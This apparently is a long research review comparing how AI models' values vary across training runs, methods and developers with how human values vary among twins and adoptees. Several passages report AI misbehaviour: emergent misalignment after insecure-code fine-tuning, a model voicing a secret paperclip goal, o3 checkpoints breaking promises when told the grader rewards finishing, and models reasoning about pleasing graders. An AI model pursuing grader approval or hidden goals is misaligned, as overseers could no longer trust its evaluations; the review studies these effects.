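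The largest models in both studies have only 410 million parameters. They learned from about 300 billion tokens, while some of the K2-Horizon models learned from more than 70 times as many. *PolyPythias* mentions an earlier set of ten runs with 7 billion parameters each, which is still small. Since larger models grew more alike in the last phase, the largest commercial models might agree more closely than these do. But that is an extrapolation across several orders of magnitude, and it concerns predictions of text, as neither study gave its models a questionnaire about values.

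### Repeating only the fine-tuning

Repeating only a later stage of training on one pretrained model is much cheaper than repeating all of it. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) did this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with two models of 7 and 11 billion parameters, and measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation level, with and without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score depends on how much the extra question changes the answer.

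Researchers fine-tuned each model on each of two sets of instructions, using three random seeds for each combination. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge scores did. Some biases were close to zero with one seed and much larger with another, but averaging over the seeds usually recovered the direction of the original model's bias.

Models with the same pretrained base had more similar patterns of bias than models with the same instructions. The average distance between two models was 1.18 if they had the same base and 1.33 if they did not, a difference of 11%. It was 1.24 if they had the same instructions and 1.28 if they did not, a difference of 4%. Most of the distance between two models remained even when they had the same base.

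The two base models differed in architecture as well as data, and Itzhak and colleagues did not repeat the pretraining of either, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a recipe from random variation between runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using models of up to a billion parameters. They found that which harmful requests a model refused depended more on its pretraining run than on its data. Experiments that repeat only the fine-tuning may therefore greatly underestimate how much two complete runs would differ.

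### Side effects that vary in size

Even within fine-tuning, chance can change the size of an unintended effect. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a model to write short, plain answers instead of long lists. Han then asked it questions about people from different social groups. The questions left out the information needed to answer them, so the correct response was "unknown".

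Although the training had nothing to do with such questions, the models from all three seeds gave more stereotyped answers than the original model. The increases were 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points, so the largest was 2.2 times the smallest. After allowing for questions with similar wording, Han could distinguish only the largest increase from zero. Testing one model twice in the same session changed its score by 0.01 points, so variation between tests does not explain the difference between seeds.

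Han also trained the model on other versions of the answers to the same 519 prompts. The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the model gave an answer other than "unknown".

| Answers used in training | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with expressions of doubt | −1.39 | −1.60 | −1.60 | 0.21 |
| Long answers cut short | −0.58 | −0.01 | −0.87 | 0.86 |
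| Short, rewritten in a plain style | +1.34 | +0.46 | +0.65 | 0.88 |
| Short, with expressions of doubt | −0.64 | +1.71 | −2.52 | 4.23 |

The range was 20 times as wide for the last set of answers as for the first, although the model and training method were the same. How much chance matters evidently depends on the content of the training data. Short answers full of doubt may have given the model less guidance on whether to commit itself, but Han's experiment doesn't establish that. Political opinions seem more predictable, since *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports the same general pattern with each of three seeds.

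Some fine-tuning has much more alarming side effects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for it in 12 open models, with two seeds each. They scored each model's answers from 0 to 10 (fully aligned) and compared training on insecure code with training on secure code. The table gives the points lost for the five models with a statistically significant effect for at least one seed, and asterisks mark the significant results.

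| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |

All five models lost points with both seeds, and each model's larger loss was between 1.2 and 2.9 times its smaller one. Only two passed the significance test with both seeds, but that count overstates how much emergent misalignment depends on luck. As in Han's main experiment, chance affected the size of the effect more than its direction.

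A difference in size or timing can still matter to a developer. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the misalignment appeared late, after the models had mostly learned to write insecure code, so stopping early usually prevented it. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint without detectable misalignment came at step 24 of 40 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who found step 24 safe in the first run and stopped there in the second would have got a misaligned model.

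These models are much larger than those researchers have pretrained repeatedly, but each run repeated only about 40 steps of fine-tuning on 5,400 examples, starting from the same finished model. Such a run is more like sending the same adult on a short course again than like raising a second child.

### Different goals from the same reward

Chance can also affect what a system learns from reward, and the clearest example comes from very simple systems. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded small agents for reaching a yellow line in a maze. The agents saw red, green and blue as separate channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. On a black background, an agent could earn the full reward by looking for either red or green.

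The researchers trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set their starting parameters and the mazes they practised in. They then put a red line and a green line in each maze. The agents with a clear preference split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. Most still moved around competently. The reward had not determined which goal they should learn, and the difference did not show while every line was yellow.

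In a further experiment with 512 agents and a white line, only one skilled agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one run in 512 produces such an agent, ten runs have a 2% chance of including one, and about 1,500 runs are needed for a 95% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek searched many measures for oddities, so it isn't surprising that they found agents that were unique in some respect. But a developer who trains one large model can't tell from that run alone whether the model is unusual.

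Results for language models are mixed. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes three runs for each of two reward functions. With a reward for accuracy, one measure of the model's behaviour was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs, and it varied more between runs than between the two reward functions. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), stable runs of a model with 3 billion parameters had almost identical reward curves with all three seeds, and unstable runs broke down at the same point. Both results can be right because training acts directly on reward, so reward may be similar in every run while behaviour that the reward doesn't measure varies, as it did in the mazes.

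Two or three runs are also too few to measure the spread well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the number of runs needed to compare two reinforcement learning methods. Its figures fit the approximate formula

n = 16(σ/δ)²,

where n is the number of runs for each method, σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the difference to detect. If σ is 5 percentage points, detecting a 5-point improvement takes 16 runs and detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 100. Almost nobody does that many.

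Value spread is a standard deviation, which is even harder to estimate from so few runs. If results follow a bell curve, three runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from half to six times the one observed. With ten runs, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times. Han's three seeds and Schreiber and Goldstein's two are therefore enough to show that chance matters, but they give little idea of how much.

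### Preferences hidden in numbers

Two runs can also differ internally in ways that don't show in their answers. Part of the evidence comes from subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on those sequences and then ask the student about animals. The student often favours cats too, although its training data never mentioned them.

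Cloud and colleagues explained this by the two models' starting parameters. Suppose teacher and student begin as copies of one network. Giving the teacher its trait moves its parameters in some direction. Training the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, even if they are only numbers, then tends to move the student's parameters in a similar direction, giving it the same trait. The same adjustments would have a different effect in a network with different starting parameters. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise argues that both models need the same starting parameters, because otherwise they won't develop the internal structures that link a preference to particular patterns of numbers.

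That requirement is too strict. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what the teacher and student had in common. They had to retrain two models because the PolyPythias models that were supposed to differ only in their starting parameters had started with the same ones. For models with 160 million parameters that learned from the same text, the table shows how many students favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did, and those students' median increase in the probability of naming that animal.

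| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| The whole pretraining run | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting parameters, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Preferences could pass between models with different starting parameters, but the effect was much weaker. Starting parameters mattered less in a second family of models, which had about a billion parameters. There, 48% of students exceeded every control when they shared only pretraining text with their teacher, compared with 37% when they shared only starting parameters. When students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible token rather than its finished sequences, copies of the same model had no consistent advantage.

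Subliminal learning also makes a small spread in values harder to interpret. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and models that learn from the same teacher may pick up the same preferences without anyone noticing. Their values would then be similar even if the teacher's were far from what the developers intended.

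## The same opinions taught by different methods and developers

Repeating one recipe shows how much chance affects a model's values. But companies use different recipes, and even if they all collected the same opinions, they might teach them in different ways. Yang Liu and colleagues tested how much the method matters in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*

The researchers took questions from American opinion surveys on which the most common answers of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups included Democrats and Republicans, people with more and less education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. The researchers made 25 reworded versions of each training question. For each pair, they varied the share of training answers that gave one group's opinion from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10, and the remaining answers gave the other group's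 opinion. Then they trained three base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on every mixture.

The researchers used three training methods. With demonstrations, a model learns to produce one group's answer to each question. With preference pairs, it learns to favour whichever of the two groups' answers the researchers marked as better, using direct preference optimization (DPO). With reward, it answers each question eight times and learns from the score of each attempt, using GRPO. Every model started with demonstrations, which taught it the answer format. Some stopped there, and others went on to preference pairs, to reward, or to both in either order.

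### How training exaggerates a majority

Suppose a share p of the training answers comes from group 1. If the trained model gives group 1's most common answer to n₁ questions and group 2's to n₂, its agreement score is

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂).

The amplification score measures how far the model exaggerates the majority in its training data. It is agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic (p = 0.7) and the model agrees with Democrats on 90 of 100 questions and with Republicans on the other 10, its agreement score is 0.9 and its amplification score is 0.2, or 20 points.

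The table shows amplification scores averaged over the eight uneven mixtures from 10% to 90%. The highest possible average is 25 points. In each path, every stage before the last used an even mixture.

| Training path | Average amplification, in points | Range across models and topics |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 15.4 | 13.2 to 17.3 |
| Demonstrations, then preference pairs | 16.5 | 13.6 to 18.0 |
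| Demonstrations, then reward | 8.9 | 1.1 to 15.2 |
| Demonstrations, preference pairs, then reward | 4.4 | 0.2 to 8.4 |
| Demonstrations, reward, then preference pairs | 12.9 | −5.7 to 17.6 |

The models exaggerated the majority in 44 of the 45 combinations of path, model and topic. The path mattered much more than the model or the topic. Averages differed by up to 12 points between the five paths, 3 between the three models and 2 between the three topics. On questions the training had not covered, the models also moved towards the majority, but less far. This shift grew little once the mixture was more uneven than about 70 to 30.

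Part of the exaggeration comes from counting only each model's most probable answer. A model that learned a 70:30 mixture perfectly would give the majority's answer a 70% probability on every question, so its most probable answer would always be the majority's. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the full probabilities and still found amplification. But this second score has a similar weakness. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes with 70% probability gets the highest possible Democratic score.

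The models' confidence is better evidence. On a scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain), confidence after training on an even mixture of demonstrations was below 0.25, so these models had learned something close to the real mixture. After training on equally even preference pairs, confidence was about 0.7, so the probabilities themselves had become lopsided even though the data were not.

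The effect was smaller when the researchers trained models to write out their reasons before choosing. These models still adopted the majority's preference but mostly didn't exaggerate it. Their agreement with it rose roughly in line with its share of the training examples, so 70% Democratic examples led to about 70% Democratic answers.

Chance made less difference. The researchers tried three seeds for the party questions only, and the standard deviation of the agreement score across seeds was between 0.012 and 0.076, depending on the model and path. But every run started from the same pretrained model, so these figures don't include any effect of chance in pretraining.

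There is also reason to doubt that the models had learned opinions at all. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, so the models had evidently learned, at least in part, which option number to give. A value is supposed to guide judgement across situations, but these preferences depended largely on the order of a list. The comparison between methods is still useful because it shows how each method handles conflicting examples, whatever the models learn from them.

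### Why the method matters

Demonstrations push a model to give each answer the right probability. If a share p of the examples give answer A, and the model gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. That is true wherever the model started.

Preference pairs change the odds of one answer against the other, relative to the odds before that stage. A setting called β controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. If a share p of the pairs favour A, the loss is lowest when

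odds of A afterwards = odds of A before × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

Liu and colleagues set β to 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. If 60% of the pairs favour A, the ratio in brackets is 1.5 and the odds of A grow 58-fold. A model that had given A a probability of 50% would end up at 98% if training ran until the loss stopped falling. Even a small chance imbalance, such as 14 of a question's 25 versions favouring the Democratic answer, would raise that answer's odds 11-fold and its probability from 50% to 92%. This may be why the models became so confident on an even mixture.

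To train with reward, the researchers drew a target answer from the mixture each time and rewarded only the attempts that matched it. If 60% of the targets are A, a model gets the most reward by always answering A, so in the long run this training should make it give only the majority answer. But GRPO learns only from differences in reward among the eight attempts. It subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation, so the model learns nothing from eight identical answers. If a model gives the minority answer 1% of the time, only about 8% of its sets of eight attempts will include it. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why reward had so little effect after training on preference pairs, which had already made the models confident.

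### What earlier training leaves behind

These differences also affect whether a developer can undo a preference. Liu and colleagues made eleven versions of one model, from almost entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic, then trained each version further on every mixture of Republican and Democratic data.

A second round of demonstrations could make every version neutral, with a mixture between 40% and 60% Democratic. Preference pairs on an even mixture left the versions close to where they started, as the formula for the odds predicts. The version that had first learned only Republican answers became neutral when 70% of the pairs favoured Democrats. Reward could not make that version neutral, even when only Democratic answers were rewarded. Training sequences that used both preference pairs and reward were generally the worst, with up to eight of the eleven versions unable to reach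 neutrality with any final mixture, depending on the model and the order.

Two models can also give the same answers to a questionnaire but differ in how easily those answers can be reversed. The researchers took models whose answers now favoured Democrats and halved the parameter changes from their last stage of training. In models that had first learned Republican answers, 59% of the Democratic answers flipped back, compared with 1% in models that had been Democratic from the start.

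Developers can also set a model's opinions without meaning to. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) followed four base models through post-training and asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. In WildChat, a common set of demonstrations taken from real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. In Alpaca, another common set that researchers generated with a language model, 67% were supportive. People use both sets mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

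Training one model on WildChat raised its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 and the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

Bhatia and colleagues found that later training on two standard sets of preference data changed these opinions much less. The preferred and rejected answers in such data mostly differ in style and express much the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. But not every change was minimal. One method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

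To test preference training with a clearer signal, the researchers generated pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the pairs favoured support for immigration, which one model already leaned towards, DPO raised that model's support by 0.53. When they favoured opposition, the model moved only partway towards it. PPO, which learns from reward but penalises the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, changed almost nothing in either direction. A model may therefore keep the opinions from its first demonstrations through several later stages, whereas many people drift away from their parents' views after leaving home.

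### Where finished models agree

Commercial models have very similar values in some respects, even though they differ in their data, their training methods and the values their developers want them to have.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, with an average μ and a standard deviation σ to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

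P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, the model chooses x 92% of the time.

The more capable two models were, the more similar their utilities. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers pretrain on much the same text. But part of the trend may come from measurement, because weaker models contradicted themselves more often, and random answers make two models look different even if they have the same underlying preferences. Short questionnaires had the same effect with the twins.

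Models can also share bad values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If other models converge on similar preferences, their values will have low variance but high bias.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same convergence in creative writing and advice. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each, and used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from one company wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

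Those scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they seem, because any two answers to the same request have a lot in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of about 0.7, and that 20–32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers about time still mentioned a river. But they point out that nobody had given people the same requests, so it is unclear how unusual this is.

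*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares one-word answers from 105 models with people's answers. The models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of 20 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers in its category, and "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conformist from one release to the next, while the fifth generation of Claude models reversed that trend. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) found a similar rise in agreement when models picked passages to highlight in web documents, with two models from 2026 agreeing about three times as much as two from 2024.

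Newer tests of values also show a good deal of agreement, and they are closer to moral judgement than naming a tree is. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026), ten models from nine companies chose between pairs of acts. Acts in the sanctity, or purity, category scored lowest with every model, and acts in the authority category scored highest with eight. In *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026), all eight models ranked universalism and security among their top three values and either power or hedonism last. People in most countries also rank power last, but they rank benevolence first.

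### Where they part

Of the same eight models, Claude Haiku, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen put universalism ahead of security among their leading values, while Grok, Mimo, Gemini and GPT-5 Nano put security ahead of universalism. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), six models proposed ways out of moral dilemmas. Justice was the first or second most common value for every model in dilemmas where it acted as an adviser. But cooperation made up 21% of the values in Llama's proposals and 6% in GPT-5's.

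Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, picked random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user about to address a board of directors wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible responses, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it. An automated process then scored each model's response on this scale, and the researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores.

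At least two models disagreed significantly in more than 220,000 of over 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. Claude models expressed ethical responsibility more often, while Gemini and Grok more often expressed emotional depth and OpenAI's models efficiency. Several models from the same company shared these tendencies, so they probably reflect the company's data or training rather than chance in one training run. Some models expressed other values, such as business effectiveness, 4.5 times as often as others did, but these differences did not correspond to which company made the model.

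The scenarios were meant to be hard, and many came from users with strong preconceptions, so the models would disagree much less often in ordinary use. These results are therefore compatible with the evidence of convergence. Suppose one model weights honesty at 0.55 and kindness at 0.45, and another does the reverse. Both will give a reply that gains 10 points of honesty and loses 2 points of kindness, but only the first will give a reply that gains 5 points of honesty and loses 5 points of kindness.

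The same thing happens with many values at once. If two models' utilities follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.9, the models will disagree on about 14% of randomly chosen pairs of outcomes. But they will disagree on nearly half of the pairs that one of them finds almost equally good, which is close to what chance would produce. The two will therefore look nearly identical on a test full of easy questions but not on a test full of dilemmas.

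Written instructions don't settle all of these dilemmas. Zhang and colleagues found 26,295 scenarios with high disagreement among five OpenAI models, although OpenAI trained all five to follow the same published specification. The models differ in size and generation, which may account for some of the disagreement, but the specification is also open to interpretation. When three models, including one of the five, judged whether responses complied with the specification, each pair of judges agreed only 68–77% of the time. One response, for example, helped a parent plan science lessons that left out evolution and climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged that it complied, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not.

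Agreement among models doesn't guarantee that they follow the specification either. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a violation of the specification, under which models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion.

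## Where the comparison between people and AI systems breaks

The human studies give very different figures for how far people's moral values diverge, depending on whether those people share genes, a home or only a country. Using one of these figures to predict how far AI systems will diverge requires first deciding which part of AI training corresponds to genes, which to the home and which to the country.

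### Genes, home, culture and chance

| In people | Possible counterpart in AI training | For the pairing | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes | Architecture, learning procedure and reward function | They influence what the learner makes of its experience | None of them includes a dislike of pain or a wish for company, and developers can change the reward function partway through |
| Genes | The pretrained model | Post-training starts from it and keeps much of it | It already contains opinions that it learned from people's writing |
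| Home | Post-training | A few people try to instil particular values | Developers choose the rewards, while parents mostly can't |
| Culture | Pretraining text | Many learners receive much the same material | A child meets a culture through people who respond to her, while a model only predicts text |
| Chance | The random seed | It makes learners differ when everything else is equal | Developers can reuse a seed, and the human leftover also includes different friends and errors in questionnaires |

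Chance in development and the random seed in training are the best match, since cloned fish and repeated training runs both turn out different without any planned difference in what they received. The other pairings are partly arbitrary, and the choice of pairing changes how much we should expect AI systems to differ. For example, a company might make two chatbots from one pretrained model by giving each different post-training. If the pretrained model counts as a genome, the chatbots are like identical twins raised apart, whose political views differed 66% as much as strangers' did. If pretraining counts as a culture, they are like people from the same country, whose general values typically differed at least 94% as much as those of any two people.

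These percentages also require a comparison with strangers, and there is no natural population of AI systems to draw strangers from. The strangers could be two commercial chatbots that learned from much the same text, or two networks that learned from unrelated data. The two networks could differ many times more than the two chatbots, so 66% of the difference between them would also be much larger.

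Another difference is that a child likes and dislikes things from birth, before she understands anyone's opinions, whereas a language model usually learns from trillions of tokens of text, including people's opinions, before it receives its first reward.

### Two kinds of error

Even a perfect pairing would tell us about only part of the error that worries Grace. Let T be the intended value on some scale, v the value that one training run produces, and m the average of v over all the runs that the recipe could produce. Then

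v − T = (v − m) + (m − T).

Square both sides and average over the runs. The cross term disappears because v − m averages zero, which leaves

mean squared distance from T = (m − T)² + mean of (v − m)² = bias² + variance.

The typical error is the square root of this. The table shows it for a recipe with a bias of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.3, and for three ways of improving that recipe.

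| | Bias | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 1 | 0.3 | 1.04 |
| All spread removed | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Bias halved | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.58 |
| All bias removed | 0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

If a training recipe has a bias of 1 point and its runs have a standard deviation of 0.3, making every run identical would reduce the root-mean-square error by only 4%, while halving the bias would reduce it by 44%. Two runs would typically differ by √2 × 0.3, or 0.42 points, whether the bias was 1 or 0, so a developer who compared the runs only with each other couldn't tell a biased recipe from an unbiased one. Comparing siblings only with each other likewise can't reveal a bias they share.

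Adoption studies compare children with a target, the values of the parents who raised them. But the bias they find may be small because parents and children have brains of the same kind, so most parents want values that children are already disposed to develop. That reason doesn't apply to AI. Suppose children would score 5 on some value without any teaching, and their parents want 5.5. Suppose an AI system would score 0 without teaching, and its developers also want 5.5. If teaching closes 90% of the gap in both cases, the children miss the target by 0.05 and the AI system misses it by 0.55, which is 11 times as much.

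Learning values from other people may require inborn mechanisms. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, simulated a learner that moved around a small grid. The learner lost 0.045 points for each step forward, and a caregiver gave it 0.4 points for reaching a green square. The caregiver left after 6,000 episodes. An ordinary reinforcement learner soon stopped going to the square, because it now only lost points by moving.

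Another learner had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. After the caregiver left, the learner received those predicted rewards and kept reaching the square as often as if the caregiver had stayed. When the researchers trained the extra network on only a twelfth of the data, the learner found loops that the network wrongly scored as good, so it collected more and more predicted reward while reaching the square less often.

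The simulation assumes that the learner wants the caregiver's approval. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner accept that any process of acquiring values needs some innate motivation. Children are born with that motivation, but developers have to supply it to AI systems. AI systems do have one advantage, which is that a finished model's parameters don't change just because the rewards have stopped.

### Learning from millions of writers

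Pretraining may supply some of what AI systems lack at the start. A child grows up among a few hundred people at most, while a language model learns from the writing of millions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that predicting all this text teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which the paper calls the Assistant and which users mostly deal with.

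On this account, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Suppose a model assigns a 99% probability that the Assistant is a conscientious engineer and 1% that it is a saboteur, and that an engineer would leave a security flaw in 5% of programs and a saboteur in 50%. Each flawed program in the training data then multiplies the odds of a saboteur by 10, so after three of them the odds are about 10 to 1 that the Assistant is a saboteur. If the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would write it equally often and the odds would stay the same.

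Treating fine-tuning as an update on evidence would explain why training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, and why the effect disappears when the prompts explicitly request such code. Marks and colleagues compare the two cases to praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting. However, they think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only an update on evidence.

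Researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The pattern also appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters, so the fine-tuning that caused the misalignment seems to have drawn on something the model learned in pretraining.

If the account is right, a model can start from a character who already dislikes cruelty, which reduces the bias. The spread between runs should also shrink, since most developers use similar text and want a similar character. But human writing contains bad examples too. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a goal of making paperclips. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, which is standard in stories about AI takeover.

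Learning from so many writers also creates variation that has no close human equivalent. One network can produce many characters, and an emotional conversation alone can move it away from the Assistant character. Comparing two training runs leaves out this variation within each run.

There may also be more to the model than the Assistant. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to complete a user's message about a coin toss. The user would pose a probability problem if the coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants of this test, the pretrained model it came from typically gave each about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had affected text that was supposed to come from the user. Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the question, and they expect that much more post-training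 could make their account less accurate.

### What spreads along with reward

Parents have little control over what a child finds rewarding, as Byrnes argues, but developers write the reward function themselves. Using the same reward function also helps keep runs alike. In a toy project described in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model chose its own rewards, and all 60 runs ended up somewhat different. One kept praising its own answers as worthy of full marks, and others claimed to have human feelings. But a mistake in the developers' reward function affects every run, so it adds to the bias.

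Reward can also spread traits that nobody meant to reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will become more common in reinforcement learning. Suppose a behaviour appears in a share π of a model's answers, and those answers score g standard deviations higher than the rest. They then score (1 − π)g above the average of all answers, and the push towards the behaviour in each batch is

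push = k × π × (1 − π) × g,

where k depends on the training recipe. A behaviour that appears in half of the answers gets 25 times the push of an equally well-rewarded one that appears in 1% of them. A behaviour that never appears gets none. This gives chance a role early on, since a rare behaviour may turn up in one run's first attempts and not in another's. It also means that what a model does before reinforcement learning is an incomplete guide to what it will do afterwards. The report's researchers found that the earlier model was informative, but that some behaviours became much more or less common.

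The behaviour itself need not be the cause of the higher score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simple simulated learner with a trait that the reward function ignores. The researchers kept the reward function the same and varied only how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good answers. How the trait spread depended on both. If a model's most accurate answers are also its most flattering, rewarding accuracy may make it more flattering. The same could happen in every run that starts from that model, and the runs would then agree.

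Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a general method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such trait is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what will score well and then does it. A toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking will become more common as training becomes more varied. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 practice attempts equally among 1,000 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practiced in just 100 attempts, while working out what the grader rewards can be practiced in all 100,000. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out rarer than such tricks and still overtake them if there are enough kinds of task. *Physics of RL* describes several of the model's assumptions as strong and unrealistic, including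 the assumption that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker at all.

The usual way to correct a wrongly learned goal is to train in more varied environments. For example, the agents that learned to look for red instead of yellow would have lost reward if their mazes had also contained red lines. But adding environments doesn't correct a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants, because it scores well in all of them.

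### Pleasing the grader

A model that pursues what its developers want and a model that pursues a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents stating that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The more the copies' behaviour differs in the direction of what each was told the grader rewards, the more the model is seeking reward.

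The researchers tested an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They gave each checkpoint a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
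| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

As training went on, the models also sided more with the grader on 14 coding tests. Their behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and developers and did not mention the grader, so the models had not simply become more responsive to documents in general.

The effect isn't universal. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) failed to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so they don't show how the finished product behaves.

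Grader-pleasing hides bias when it does occur. A questionnaire might show little difference between training runs because each resulting model gives the answer it has learned will score well. Children do something similar when they go to church to please their parents, but they eventually leave home, and researchers can then ask them again. An AI system may treat any test as more grading. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

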